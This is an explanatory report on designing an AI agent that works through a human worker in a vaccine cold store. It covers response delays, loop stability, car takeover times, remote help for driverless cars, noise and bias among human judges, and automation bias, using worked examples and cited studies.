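Time spent waiting in a queue is the part of the delay most likely to become excessive. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random and one worker deals with them in order. The average wait is her average job time multiplied by u / (1 − u), where u is the share of her time that is already taken. If jobs average six minutes and vary a good deal in length, a request waits 6 minutes on average when she is busy half the time, 24 minutes when she is busy 80% of the time, and 54 minutes at 90%. Filling the last gaps in her day therefore gets a little more work done but makes her response to emergencies much slower. Letting urgent requests jump the queue helps a lot,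 because they then wait only for her to finish the current job.

### Reaction time and Hick's law

A person who is expecting a flash of light and has one button to press takes about 0.2 seconds. With more possible signals and responses, she takes longer. In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick published experiments in which people pressed the key that matched whichever of up to ten lamps came on. Their reaction times fitted a formula now known as Hick's law:

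RT = a + b log2(n + 1)

Here n is the number of equally likely alternatives, a is the time for everything except choosing, and b is the extra time for each doubling of n + 1. The added 1 allows for the possibility that no signal comes. If, for example, a is 0.05 seconds and b is 0.15 seconds, a person takes 0.20 seconds with one alternative, 0.35 with three, 0.50 with seven and 0.65 with fifteen. Practice reduces b, and so does putting each button beside its own light.

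Hick's law helps in designing an alarm panel for an operator who has seconds to act. It hardly matters in the cold store, where cutting the worker's options from fifteen to one would save less than half a second out of 15 minutes. The law also applies only when a person already knows the possible responses. If she has to work out whether six trays will fit in the second refrigerator, her time depends on how hard the problem is, and the agent could save her more time by telling her which shelf to use.

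### Why late corrections can make things worse

Delay can make a loop unstable as well as slow, because each correction answers a state that has already passed.

Suppose the agent has to bring a refrigerator from 9 °C down to 5 °C. In each round, the worker adjusts the dial by the number of degrees the agent requests, and the temperature changes by that amount by the next round. With an up-to-date reading, the agent would request 4 degrees of cooling and be done. The table shows what happens when every reading arrives one round late, comparing an agent that corrects the full error in each reading with one that corrects half.

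| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects all of the error (°C) | 9 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Corrects half of the error (°C) | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |

In round 3 the refrigerator is at its 5 °C target, but the agent is acting on the 9 °C reading from round 2 and orders another 4 degrees of cooling. The temperature falls to 1 °C, which is too cold for the vaccines, and then swings between 1 and 9 °C indefinitely, even though every reading was accurate and the worker followed every instruction. The more cautious agent takes longer to reach 5 °C, but it overshoots by one degree and then settles.

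### The crossover model

Engineers met the same problem in aircraft. From the 1950s the American engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues measured how people use a control to keep a moving marker on target, and how this changes with the machine. They found that people act early with a sluggish machine and smooth their movements with a lively one, so that person and machine together behave in much the same way each time. The crossover model describes this behavior: the gap between marker and target shrinks at a rate proportional to the gap the person saw a moment earlier.

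The crossover frequency, w, measures how quickly the person corrects errors. If w is 3 radians per second, she removes error at a rate of three times its current size per second. She can mostly cancel disturbances that vary more slowly than w, but not faster ones.

To see how much delay such a loop can stand, imagine that the error swings back and forth in a regular wave. The loop behaves like an integrator, meaning that corrections accumulate over time like water in a tank, and this alone puts their effect a quarter of a cycle behind, or π/2 radians. A delay of t seconds puts it a further wt behind. If the total reaches half a cycle, or π, each correction takes effect when the error has already reversed, and so adds to it. The phase margin is the amount of lag still to spare:

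phase margin = π − π/2 − wt = π/2 − wt

The loop is stable only if wt is less than π/2. With w at 3 radians per second and a delay of 0.3 seconds, wt is 0.9 and the margin is 0.67 radians, or about 38 degrees. At the same w, the loop stops being stable when the delay reaches about 0.52 seconds. Someone who responds two or three tenths of a second slower than usual could therefore make a steady loop swing more and more widely, unless she also corrects more gently. Halving w doubles the range of delays at which the loop is stable.

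The formula also works for slow loops that behave like integrators. With the cold store's 15-minute delay, w has to stay below about 0.1 per minute, so an agent that adjusts the temperature through the worker should remove less than a tenth of the error each minute, preferably much less.

McRuer's model describes a practised person who attends to one task continuously, not a worker who answers messages between deliveries. In *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design*, Protte, Fahr and Quevedo (2020) object more broadly that most control models hide people's capacity to decide. In the cold store, the formula is more useful as a reason to avoid hasty corrections than as a way to predict what the worker will do.

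### A refrigerator that fails

Some problems need only one correction, so the loop can't oscillate, and the correction only has to arrive in time. Suppose a vaccine refrigerator fails and its contents will pass 8 °C in 30 minutes. A thermometer sends the agent a reading every 10 minutes, the worker takes 8 minutes to respond, and moving the stock takes 6. If the refrigerator fails just after a reading, the whole process takes 10 + 8 + 6 = 24 minutes, and the vaccines are safe with 6 minutes to spare.

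If she takes 20 minutes to respond, the total can reach 36 minutes, long enough for the vaccines to get too warm. She would still save them about 40% of the time, when the next reading came within 4 minutes of the failure. Her employer could therefore see several narrow successes and conclude that a 20-minute response was good enough.

More frequent readings would help. With one every minute, the total is 27 minutes even when the worker takes 20 minutes to respond. But all these totals assume that the agent detects the failure from the first reading after it. A refrigerator that warms from 5 to 8 °C in 30 minutes is only 0.1 °C warmer after one minute, and the agent might reasonably take that for noise. If it gets readings every 10 minutes and waits for a second one to be sure, the original 24 minutes become 34, so an agent that relies on a slow worker needs to decide quickly.

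### Taking over a car

The most thorough measurements of how quickly people respond to a machine's request for help come from cars. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself and the driver may watch a video but must take over when the car can't handle a situation. Takeover time usually runs from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees.

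In 2019 Zhang, de Winter and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 129 studies of takeover time. The mean times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) notes that each value in the same data is the mean for an experimental condition, not one person's time. The range therefore understates how much drivers differ.

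Takeover times are also skewed, with a minority of drivers taking far longer than average. In one study that Liang and colleagues tabulate, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. A driver two standard deviations slower would need about 8 seconds, more than the seven that many experiments allow. The situation wasn't urgent, though, so some of them might have been able to respond faster. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers on real roads that averaged only 1.14 seconds, but those drivers were probably test drivers already watching the road.

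A fast takeover may also be a bad one. People respond sooner when they have less time. In one experiment, drivers took over in 2.10 seconds when given five seconds' notice and in 2.89 seconds when given seven. But short notice tends to produce overreactions and worse driving. Getting hands back on the wheel is close to a reflex and takes about as long in hard situations as in easy ones, but working out what the traffic is doing takes longer when the situation is hard. A driver who has stopped following the road may therefore have both hands on the wheel before she understands why she needs to take over.

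Liang and colleagues therefore recommend adding a buffer to the expected takeover time. They calculated a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a mean buffer of 6 seconds from the notice periods recommended in ten studies. Notice can also be too long, since drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it.

Driver response time is harder to measure in everyday driving than in a simulator. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that drivers often take over without any request, so there is no request to time them from. The researchers instead compared the driver's first action with the moment the automation switched off.

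In the cold store, a reply of "on my way" ten seconds after the message shows only that the worker has begun to respond, like a driver putting their hands on the wheel when taking over from an automated car. The agent should measure the time from the message until the right trays are in a working refrigerator with the door shut.

### Remote help for driverless cars

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so when its software can't interpret a scene, it sends a request to someone in an office. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works, and all seven replied that the software drives and the staff advise. Staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can't steer or brake the vehicles, and a truck follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so (Aurora, 2026). These remote workers mostly act as sensors, reporting what is in the scene,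 or as approvers, accepting a path that the vehicle proposes.

Tesla's reply describes an exception in which its staff can, as a last resort, take direct control of a stopped car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said it had never used the tool outside training.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If each request took 30 seconds of an agent's time (an illustrative figure), 70 agents could handle at most 2.8 requests per vehicle per hour, and waits would lengthen well before requests reached that limit. Nobody outside Waymo can tell how close it comes to the limit, because none of the seven companies disclosed how often staff intervene. They were more open about how long a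 signal takes to travel between vehicle and office, and *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares these delays.

| Company | One-way transmission delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to office, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms for US staff, 250 ms for staff abroad |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
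| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed |

These numbers matter less for advice than they seem to. Waymo's reply gives the average time from request to advice as "a matter of seconds", and most of that time must go to finding an agent and letting her look and answer. Using staff in the Philippines adds about 0.2 seconds to the round trip. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has announced a bill that would set standards for transmission delay, but a limit on transmission delay alone would not cover most of the vehicle's wait.

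Transmission delay matters far more when a person drives remotely. In the crossover example, a driver whose own delay is 0.3 seconds could tolerate a total delay of 0.52 seconds. Waymo's US connection would add 0.3 seconds for the round trip, bringing the total to 0.6 seconds, and the driver would lose control unless she steered more gently. This fits the research cited in the Senate report, which suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's low speed limit also makes sense, because a slower car can be steered more gently.

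The clearest failure on record seems to have had little to do with delay. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children. According to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. That is possible, but the car had already stopped, so it could have waited several more seconds for a better answer.

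The companies say their vehicles reject unsafe advice. A vehicle can check a suggested path for obstacles, but it is much less able to check remote staff's answer to a question its own software couldn't resolve. Remote staff are only part of the problem. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported in November 2026 that US regulators were investigating nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations, most of which came after a software update meant to prevent them.

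### Designing for late answers

The most important remedy is to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. If Aurora's staff don't respond, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. But stopping can also cause harm. In *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, Pho (2026) reports on proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

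The cold-store agent is worse off than the truck, because its only actuator is the person who isn't answering. It can put the stock on hold so that no clinic receives it, but it can't keep the stock cold. The employer has to arrange that separately, with backup power or a second person the agent can call.

A second person helps only if the agent calls in time. In the refrigerator example, detection can use up 10 of the 30 minutes and moving the stock takes 6, so somebody has to start moving it within 14 minutes of the first message. If the agent calls the second person after 5 minutes of silence, and he also takes 8 minutes to respond, he starts at minute 13. If the agent waits 10 minutes before calling, the second person starts at minute 18 and the stock is lost.

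Instructions should also expire. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands from reaching its vehicles. If the worker reads "move the trays to the second refrigerator" an hour late, the second refrigerator may have failed by then. The message should give a time after which she must ask again before acting.

Advance warning removes the delays before the work. If the agent writes "refrigerator 1 is warming, you may need to move six trays at 10:20", she can finish unloading and clear a shelf first. In the illustrative breakdown, that could cut her response from 8 minutes to about 1. The agent should save such warnings for real trends, or she will learn to ignore them, as drivers do.

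Batching, or sending several requests together, reduces interruptions and walking but makes requests wait. If the agent sends routine instructions every two hours, the average one is an hour old when it goes out. That delay is fine for a stock count but can do serious damage when a refrigerator has failed, so the agent should send urgent requests separately. When the staff who handle requests are overloaded, the operator can also reduce the number of requests. Zoox, for example, monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary.

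Decisions that must be made faster than a person can respond shouldn't depend on a person. When a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph struck a child in Santa Monica, it braked by itself, according to the NTSB. A remote human agent then called the emergency services and directed the car to the curb. The car had to brake within a fraction of a second, but the call could take longer and needed someone who could talk to a dispatcher. The cold store can divide its work in the same way. A thermostat should control the compressor, and an alarm on the refrigerator door should sound without waiting for the agent to write a message. The worker can be left to move the trays if her slowest likely response, not just her average one, fits within the 30 minutes.

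## Variation between and within human judges

The calculations so far assume that the cold store has one worker with fixed error rates. If a colleague covers her afternoons, the agent will receive reports from two people who may describe the same tray differently. The first worker may also contradict herself, calling a tray sound on Monday and damaged on Friday though it has not changed.

### Bias and noise

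Bias is the average error of a set of judgements, and noise is unwanted variability among judgements that should be the same. If every worker grades every tray two points too severely, their grades have bias but no noise. A common measure of overall error is the average of the squared errors, which gives large errors extra weight. It splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

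Here noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Equal amounts of bias and noise are equally harmful by this measure, and errors in opposite directions don't cancel. For example, discarding a sound tray doesn't make up for sending a damaged one to a clinic. The formula gives equal weight to those two mistakes, but an employer who is more worried about sending out damaged trays might reasonably accept some bias towards severity.

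In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise further. Level noise comes from differences between people's averages, as when one worker is strict about everything. Pattern noise comes from differences in how people treat particular cases, as when one worker minds stained labels and another minds dented corners. Occasion noise comes from changes in one person's judgments over time. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman and his coauthors gave the example of judges whose sentences vary with the outside temperature.

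Suppose three workers grade the damage on the same three trays from 0 to 20 on Monday and again on Friday, without realising that they are the same trays. The grades are illustrative.

| Worker | Tray 1 (correct grade 10) | Tray 2 (correct grade 6) | Tray 3 (correct grade 8) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14, 16 | 9, 7 | 9, 11 | +3 |
| Ben | 10, 8 | 7, 9 | 6, 8 | 0 |
| Cara | 8, 10 | 6, 4 | 11, 9 | 0 |

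The mean squared error of these 18 grades is 6, which breaks down as follows.

- Bias contributes 1, because the grades are one point too high on average.
- Level noise contributes 2. The workers' average errors of 3, 0 and 0 differ from the overall average by 2, −1 and −1, and the squares of these average 2.
- Pattern noise also contributes 2. Even allowing for her general severity, Ana is two points harder on tray 1 than on trays in general, as Ben is on tray 2 and Cara on tray 3. Each is one point easier on the other two trays.
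- Occasion noise contributes 1, because each pair of grades lies one point either side of its average.

An employer can measure noise by asking several people to grade the same trays, even without knowing the correct grades. Bias is harder to measure because the employer needs the correct grades for comparison.

### How much specialists disagree

Kahneman helped run a test of this kind, called a noise audit, at an insurance company. In Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), he describes asking about 50 underwriters to price the same realistic cases, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* gives the number as 48 and the year as 2015. The researchers picked random pairs of underwriters and divided the difference between each pair's premiums by their average.

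*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, describes an audit in which the median difference between underwriters' quotes was 55%. A customer could therefore get a quote of $10,000 from one underwriter and $17,600 from another. Claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, differed by 43%. *Noise* reports that 828 senior executives in various industries, asked how much variation they expected in expert judgements, gave a median answer of 10%. The audit can't show which underwriters were right, since nobody knows the correct premium.

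Medical judgments can be checked against a reference answer, though an imperfect one. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared 6,900 readings by 115 American pathologists with the consensus of three experts. Each pathologist read 60 slides from a set of 240 biopsies. In the table, atypia means abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer, and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) is a growth of abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct.

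| Experts' consensus | Same diagnosis | More severe | Less severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

Overall, 75.3% of readings matched the consensus. Readings of atypia were biased as well as noisy, since pathologists were twice as likely to choose a milder diagnosis as a more severe one. The experts had also disagreed with each other, and before they met to discuss the slides, all three had given the same diagnosis for only 75% of them. Elmore and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has shown that the experts' diagnoses predict patients' outcomes any better.

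The overall figure probably makes everyday diagnosis look worse than it is. Atypia made up 30% of the test set but only 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice, where pathologists can also look at more slides and consult a colleague.

*Diagnostic Reproducibility* (Jackson, Frederick and colleagues, 2016) tested whether pathologists repeat their own diagnoses by showing them the same 60 slides twice, at least nine months apart. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, apparently citing this study although it gives the gap as six months, reports that pathologists repeated their diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS cases and 53% of atypia cases. These rates are close to the rates of agreement with the experts, which suggests that much of the disagreement over atypia comes from borderline slides that the same person could call either way.

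Bridge inspection is closer to grading trays, because inspectors look at an object in the field and give it a number. For the US Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), 49 state inspectors rated the decks, superstructures and substructures of the same six bridges from 0 to 9, with higher ratings for better condition. On average, the inspectors' ratings of the same part included between four and five different values.

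At most 52% of the inspectors' ratings could have been correct, whatever the true ratings were, because that is the share that matched the most common rating for each part. If two neighbouring ratings can both be right for the same part, the limit rises to 81%.

The proportions of bias and noise varied from part to part. One deck had a reference rating of 4, but inspectors gave it 5.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.92, so bias contributed 1.44 to the mean squared error and noise 0.85. For one substructure with a reference rating of 6, the average was 6.1 and the standard deviation 0.89, so nearly all the error was noise. Inspectors also tended to rate towards the middle of the scale. On average, they rated parts in good condition 0.25 points too low and parts in poor condition 0.55 points too high, which made the parts most in need of repair look better than they were.

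Most inspectors tended to rate either too high or too low across different parts of a bridge, but correcting each inspector's average error would remove only about a fifth of the variance. The standard deviation of the errors was 0.95 across all inspectors and averaged 0.84 within a single inspector's ratings. The inspectors rated each part once, so the study can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise in the remaining variance.

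### Measuring agreement

A raw percentage of agreement can mislead when most cases get the same answer. Suppose two workers inspect the cold store's trays separately, both with the illustrative hit rate of 85% and false-alarm rate of 3%. If 2% of trays are damaged, they will agree on 94% of them. But two people who each reported 4.6% of trays at random, without looking, would agree on 91%. The statistic kappa adjusts for this:

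kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is about 0.30 for the two workers. Adjusting for chance also matters in *Towards a New Standard*, in which two pathologists judged whether images contained artefacts (flaws in the image). They agreed on 84.2% of images, but kappa was only 0.355 because chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement. They agreed on 97.3% of images about whether a tumour was present, with a kappa of 0.942.

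However, kappa depends on how common damage is as well as on the workers' skill. If half the trays were damaged, the two workers' kappa would rise to 0.68, even though their hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same and they agreed on fewer trays.

For numerical grades, the intraclass correlation is the share of variance that comes from real differences between the trays. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cara, the variance between trays is 2.67 and the noise variance is 5, so the intraclass correlation is 2.67 / 7.67, or about 0.35. If the trays had differed twice as much, the correlation would have been 0.68 with the same noise. Neither statistic detects a bias that everyone shares.

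### A consistent agent with inconsistent reports

An AI agent can apply one rule to every report and still treat identical trays differently. If it discards every tray graded 12 or higher, it will discard tray 1 if it uses either of Ana's grades and keep it if it uses any of Ben's or Cara's. Its log will look consistent because the agent followed the rule every time.

Suppose Ana works mornings and Ben takes over at two o'clock. Average grades will then fall by three points every afternoon. An agent that ignores who is reporting may respond as if the trays had changed, perhaps by complaining to the courier who delivers in the morning.

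If Ana inspects all of one supplier's deliveries and Ben all of another's, the agent can't tell a careless supplier from a severe inspector, even if every report names its inspector and however many reports it collects. If its developers train it on those reports, it may attribute Ana's severity to the supplier and keep acting on that mistake after she has left. Ben has to inspect some of Ana's trays to separate the inspector's effect from the supplier's, and a few at each handover would be a good start.

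The agent can turn noise in the reports into real changes in the store. Suppose a refrigerator is at exactly 5 °C, but workers read its needle thermometer from different angles, giving readings with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. If the agent corrects the full apparent error after every reading, the true temperature will soon vary with the same standard deviation. If it corrects only a fifth of the apparent error each time, the true temperature's standard deviation will be about 0.17 °C.

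### Averaging several judgements

Averaging reduces noise, but by less than people might expect when judges make similar mistakes. If n judges have equally noisy errors and each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of their average, as a share of one judge's variance, is

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Averaging the answers of three judges leaves 33% of a single judge's error variance if their errors are independent (r = 0), but 60% if the correlation between their errors is r = 0.4. At that correlation, even averaging a hundred judges leaves about 41%. Errors become correlated when judges have the same training, look in the same bad light or talk before they answer.

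Averaging also does not remove bias that the judges share. If the agent averaged all six illustrative grades for each tray, every result would still be one point too high. Asking the same person again helps even less, because it reduces only that person's occasion noise. Averaging Ana's two grades for each tray would reduce her mean squared error from 12 to 11.

For categories such as diagnoses, a second opinion serves a similar purpose to averaging. *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) used the 115 pathologists' readings to simulate 12 ways of arranging one. According to Cutler and Kolter's summary, a second opinion on every case reduced misclassifications from 24.7% to 18%, a useful gain that still left nearly three-quarters of the errors.

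Three grades for every tray would also take three times the work. The agent could avoid most of the extra work by asking for more grades only when the first is close to the point where its decision would change.

### Estimating error rates without the answers

An average gives a careless worker as much weight as a careful one. To weight them properly, the agent needs their error rates, but it usually doesn't know which trays were really damaged. The statisticians Dawid and Skene offered a way to estimate error rates without knowing the true answers in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979).

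1. Guess which trays are damaged, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate each worker's hit rate and false-alarm rate and the share of damaged trays.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each tray is damaged, as with a single worker's reports.
4. Recalculate the rates from these probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each inspect the same 1,000 trays after a rough delivery and report only whether each tray is damaged.

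| Who reports damage | Trays |
|---|---|
| All three | 93 |
| Ana and Ben | 41 |
| Ana and Cara | 41 |
| Ben and Cara | 13 |
| Ana only | 30 |
| Ben only | 73 |
| Cara only | 73 |
| Nobody | 636 |

By majority vote, 188 trays are damaged. Measured against the majority vote, Ana has a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, while Ben and Cara each have 78% and 9%. Because Ana appears more reliable, the next round gives her reports more weight, which raises her estimated reliability further. The estimates settle at 95% and 2% for Ana, and 70% and 10% for both Ben and Cara.

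The method's results now differ from the majority's for two groups of trays. Without anyone opening a tray to check, it gives each of the 30 trays that only Ana reported a 56% chance of being damaged, and each of the 13 that only Ben and Cara reported a 39% chance.

This works only if the workers' errors are independent once we know whether a tray is damaged. If Ben and Cara inspect together and always give the same answer, the method will treat their agreement as proof of accuracy, estimate that they never make mistakes, and count every disagreement as Ana's error. With the same true error rates as before, her estimated hit rate would fall to about 61% and her estimated false-alarm rate would rise to about 9%, even though she is the best of the three inspectors.

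The method can also get the answers backwards if most workers are wrong more often than right. It can't determine everyone's error rates from a single set of reports by two workers, because too many combinations of rates would fit the same counts. It can't work with only one worker's reports either, so the original cold store would have to borrow other people for a while. When damage is rare, the method needs a great many trays, each inspected by several people.

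### Reference samples and clearer scales

A more direct remedy is to have everyone grade a few trays with known or agreed grades. The agent can then subtract each worker's average error from her later reports. In the illustrative example, this would remove the bias and the level noise, cutting the mean squared error from 6 to 3. The bridge inspectors' ratings would improve much less, because level noise was a small part of their variation. Workers will need to grade the samples again from time to time, since their severity may change. For borderline cases, the agreed grade may only be a compromise between experts.

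Shared criteria may reduce pattern noise as well. *Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia at the Margin of Lumpectomy* compares earlier studies of borderline breast samples. In one, five pathologists did not all agree on any slide. In another, six pathologists who were first given standard criteria and training all agreed on 58% of slides. The two studies used different people and slides, so we can't credit the whole difference to the criteria.

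A scale with written definitions can still leave a lot of room for judgement. On the bridge inspectors' scale, a rating of 6 meant "minor deterioration" in structural elements, while a 5 allowed for minor cracking in elements that were still sound. Many bridges could fit either description. The cold-store agent would do better to ask how many vials are cracked and whether any liquid has leaked than to ask for a damage grade out of 20. It should still ask separately whether the worker noticed anything else.

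### When disagreement is useful

Some researchers object to treating all disagreement as error. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that people who label data often disagree for good reasons, such as an ambiguous example, and that developers lose information when they reduce the labels to a single answer. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*, collected about 50 judgements on each of 10,000 small photographs and trained image classifiers on the spread of answers. These classifiers performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images than classifiers trained on one label per photograph.

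When the pathologists called a case easy, 81% of their diagnoses matched the experts' consensus, compared with 62% when they called it difficult. Of the 27 who read one slide of atypia, 13 called it atypia, nine chose a milder diagnosis and five a more severe one. For one slide of invasive cancer, 28 of 29 agreed. A system that kept only the most common diagnosis for each slide would lose this difference in agreement.

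Not all noise is useful. If Ana grades every tray three points higher than Ben, their disagreement about tray 14 reveals nothing about tray 14. The agent should first correct for such habits, then look at which trays the workers still disagree about. It can learn more by having the same people grade those trays again later. If they each change their answer, the tray is probably a borderline case, and the agent should put it on hold and ask for a closer inspection. If they each give the same answer as before, they may be applying different standards. For example, Ana may count a stained label as damage while Ben doesn't. Someone with authority over the store then has to decide whether it counts. More inspections won't settle that, and neither will Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes that every tray has one correct answer.

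## Automation bias and complacency

An AI agent can cause a worker to make errors in her reports by telling her what it believes before she has looked. Suppose a courier mentions that he dropped a box, and the agent writes to the worker, "Tray 12 is damaged, confirm?" If she replies "yes", she may have seen the damage, or she may have assumed that the agent knew.

### Errors of commission and omission

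Automation bias means giving a machine's output too much weight. It leads to errors of commission, when people act on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Alan Swain's classification of errors uses the same two terms, but in automation bias the machine's output has to contribute to the error.

| Term | Meaning | In the cold store |
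|---|---|---|
| Commission error | Acting on wrong advice | She discards a sound tray because the agent called it damaged |
| Omission error | Missing a problem the machine didn't flag | She walks past a leaking tray that isn't on the agent's list |
| Complacency | Checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants | She stops reading the thermometer because the alarm has always worked |
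| Anchoring | Staying too close to the first figure one hears | The agent expects a shelf to be 80% full, it looks 60% full to her, and she reports 75% |
| Justified trust | Relying on a machine as much as its reliability warrants | She leaves the compressor to the thermostat |
| Algorithm aversion | Giving a machine's output too little weight | She ignores a correct warning because the agent was wrong last week |

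Complacency concerns how much a person checks, while automation bias concerns the answers she gives. A complacent worker makes no errors as long as the machine is right, so her employer can't detect complacency from results alone and has to find out how often she checks. How much checking is enough depends on what it costs and what it saves. Suppose that reading a refrigerator's thermometer takes $1 of the worker's time and would save $5,000 of vaccine if the alarm had failed to report that the refrigerator was warm. If the alarm fails in this way on one day in 1,000, a daily reading saves $5 on average, so skipping it is complacent. If it fails on one day in 10,000, the reading saves only 50 cents on average, so skipping it is justified trust.

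Algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified an airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people turned against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperformed people overall.

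### When following wrong advice is reasonable

A person who accepts a wrong output hasn't necessarily shown any bias. Suppose the agent's warnings about damage are right 90% of the time (an illustrative figure), because it has information that the worker lacks, such as the courier's message. It warns her about tray 12, and she looks and sees nothing wrong. Her hit rate is 85% and her false-alarm rate is 3%, so the chance that the tray is damaged anyway is

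(0.9 × 0.15) / (0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.97) ≈ 0.58

If she had to guess, she should trust the warning over her own eyes. Sometimes the tray would turn out to be sound, and she would have made a commission error despite reasoning correctly. If the warnings were right only 60% of the time, the chance of damage would be 19%, and she should trust her eyes instead. Deferring to the agent is the better guess only if its warnings are right more than about 87% of the time.

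To show that advice caused an error, researchers also need to know what people would have answered without it. Suppose the agent calls 100 undamaged trays damaged, and the worker agrees about 20 of them. If she would have reported only three as damaged without the advice, it probably caused 17 errors. If the trays were so badly scratched that she would have reported 18 anyway, the advice probably caused about two.

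Researchers can get this comparison from a separate group that receives no advice, or from the same people's answers before they receive advice. They can also give some participants the same advice from a human adviser, which shows whether people defer to machines in particular or to advice in general. Many well-known experiments on automation bias lack at least one of these comparisons.

### From cockpits to clinics

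The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, as airliners gained more automated aids. They described it as a shortcut in which people use a machine's output instead of looking for information and weighing it themselves. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to announce than students without it. They also followed its wrong directions when accurate instruments contradicted them.

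In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and argued that both arise from how people divide their attention. They found both in experts and beginners, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt extended the subject to health care in a 2012 review. They proposed counting "negative consultations", in which a person changes a correct answer to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report in *Stuck on Suggestions* that the studies in that review found rates of 6% to 11%. They also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of an incorrect judgement by 26%.

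### How often wrong advice changes a right answer

Rosbach and colleagues used the same measure in their own experiment. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this first alone, then two weeks later with an AI program's estimates. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share for one kind of DNA test.

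In 38 of the 560 answers given with AI help (about 7%), an expert whose unaided estimate was on the correct side of the 25% threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29, an expert followed the AI from the wrong side to the correct one. The average error of the estimates still fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no time limit.

The 7% may overstate how much harm the AI caused, because no group of experts did the task twice without it. Pathologists often contradict their own earlier readings of borderline slides (see the previous section), so some of the 38 experts' answers might have changed even without the AI.

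In another respect, the figure understates the problem, because it is a share of all 560 answers, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate by adopting an AI's error in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the pathologists adopted its error in 10% of the cases where they could have. If an AI is rarely wrong, it will spoil only a small share of all answers even when people accept most of its mistakes.

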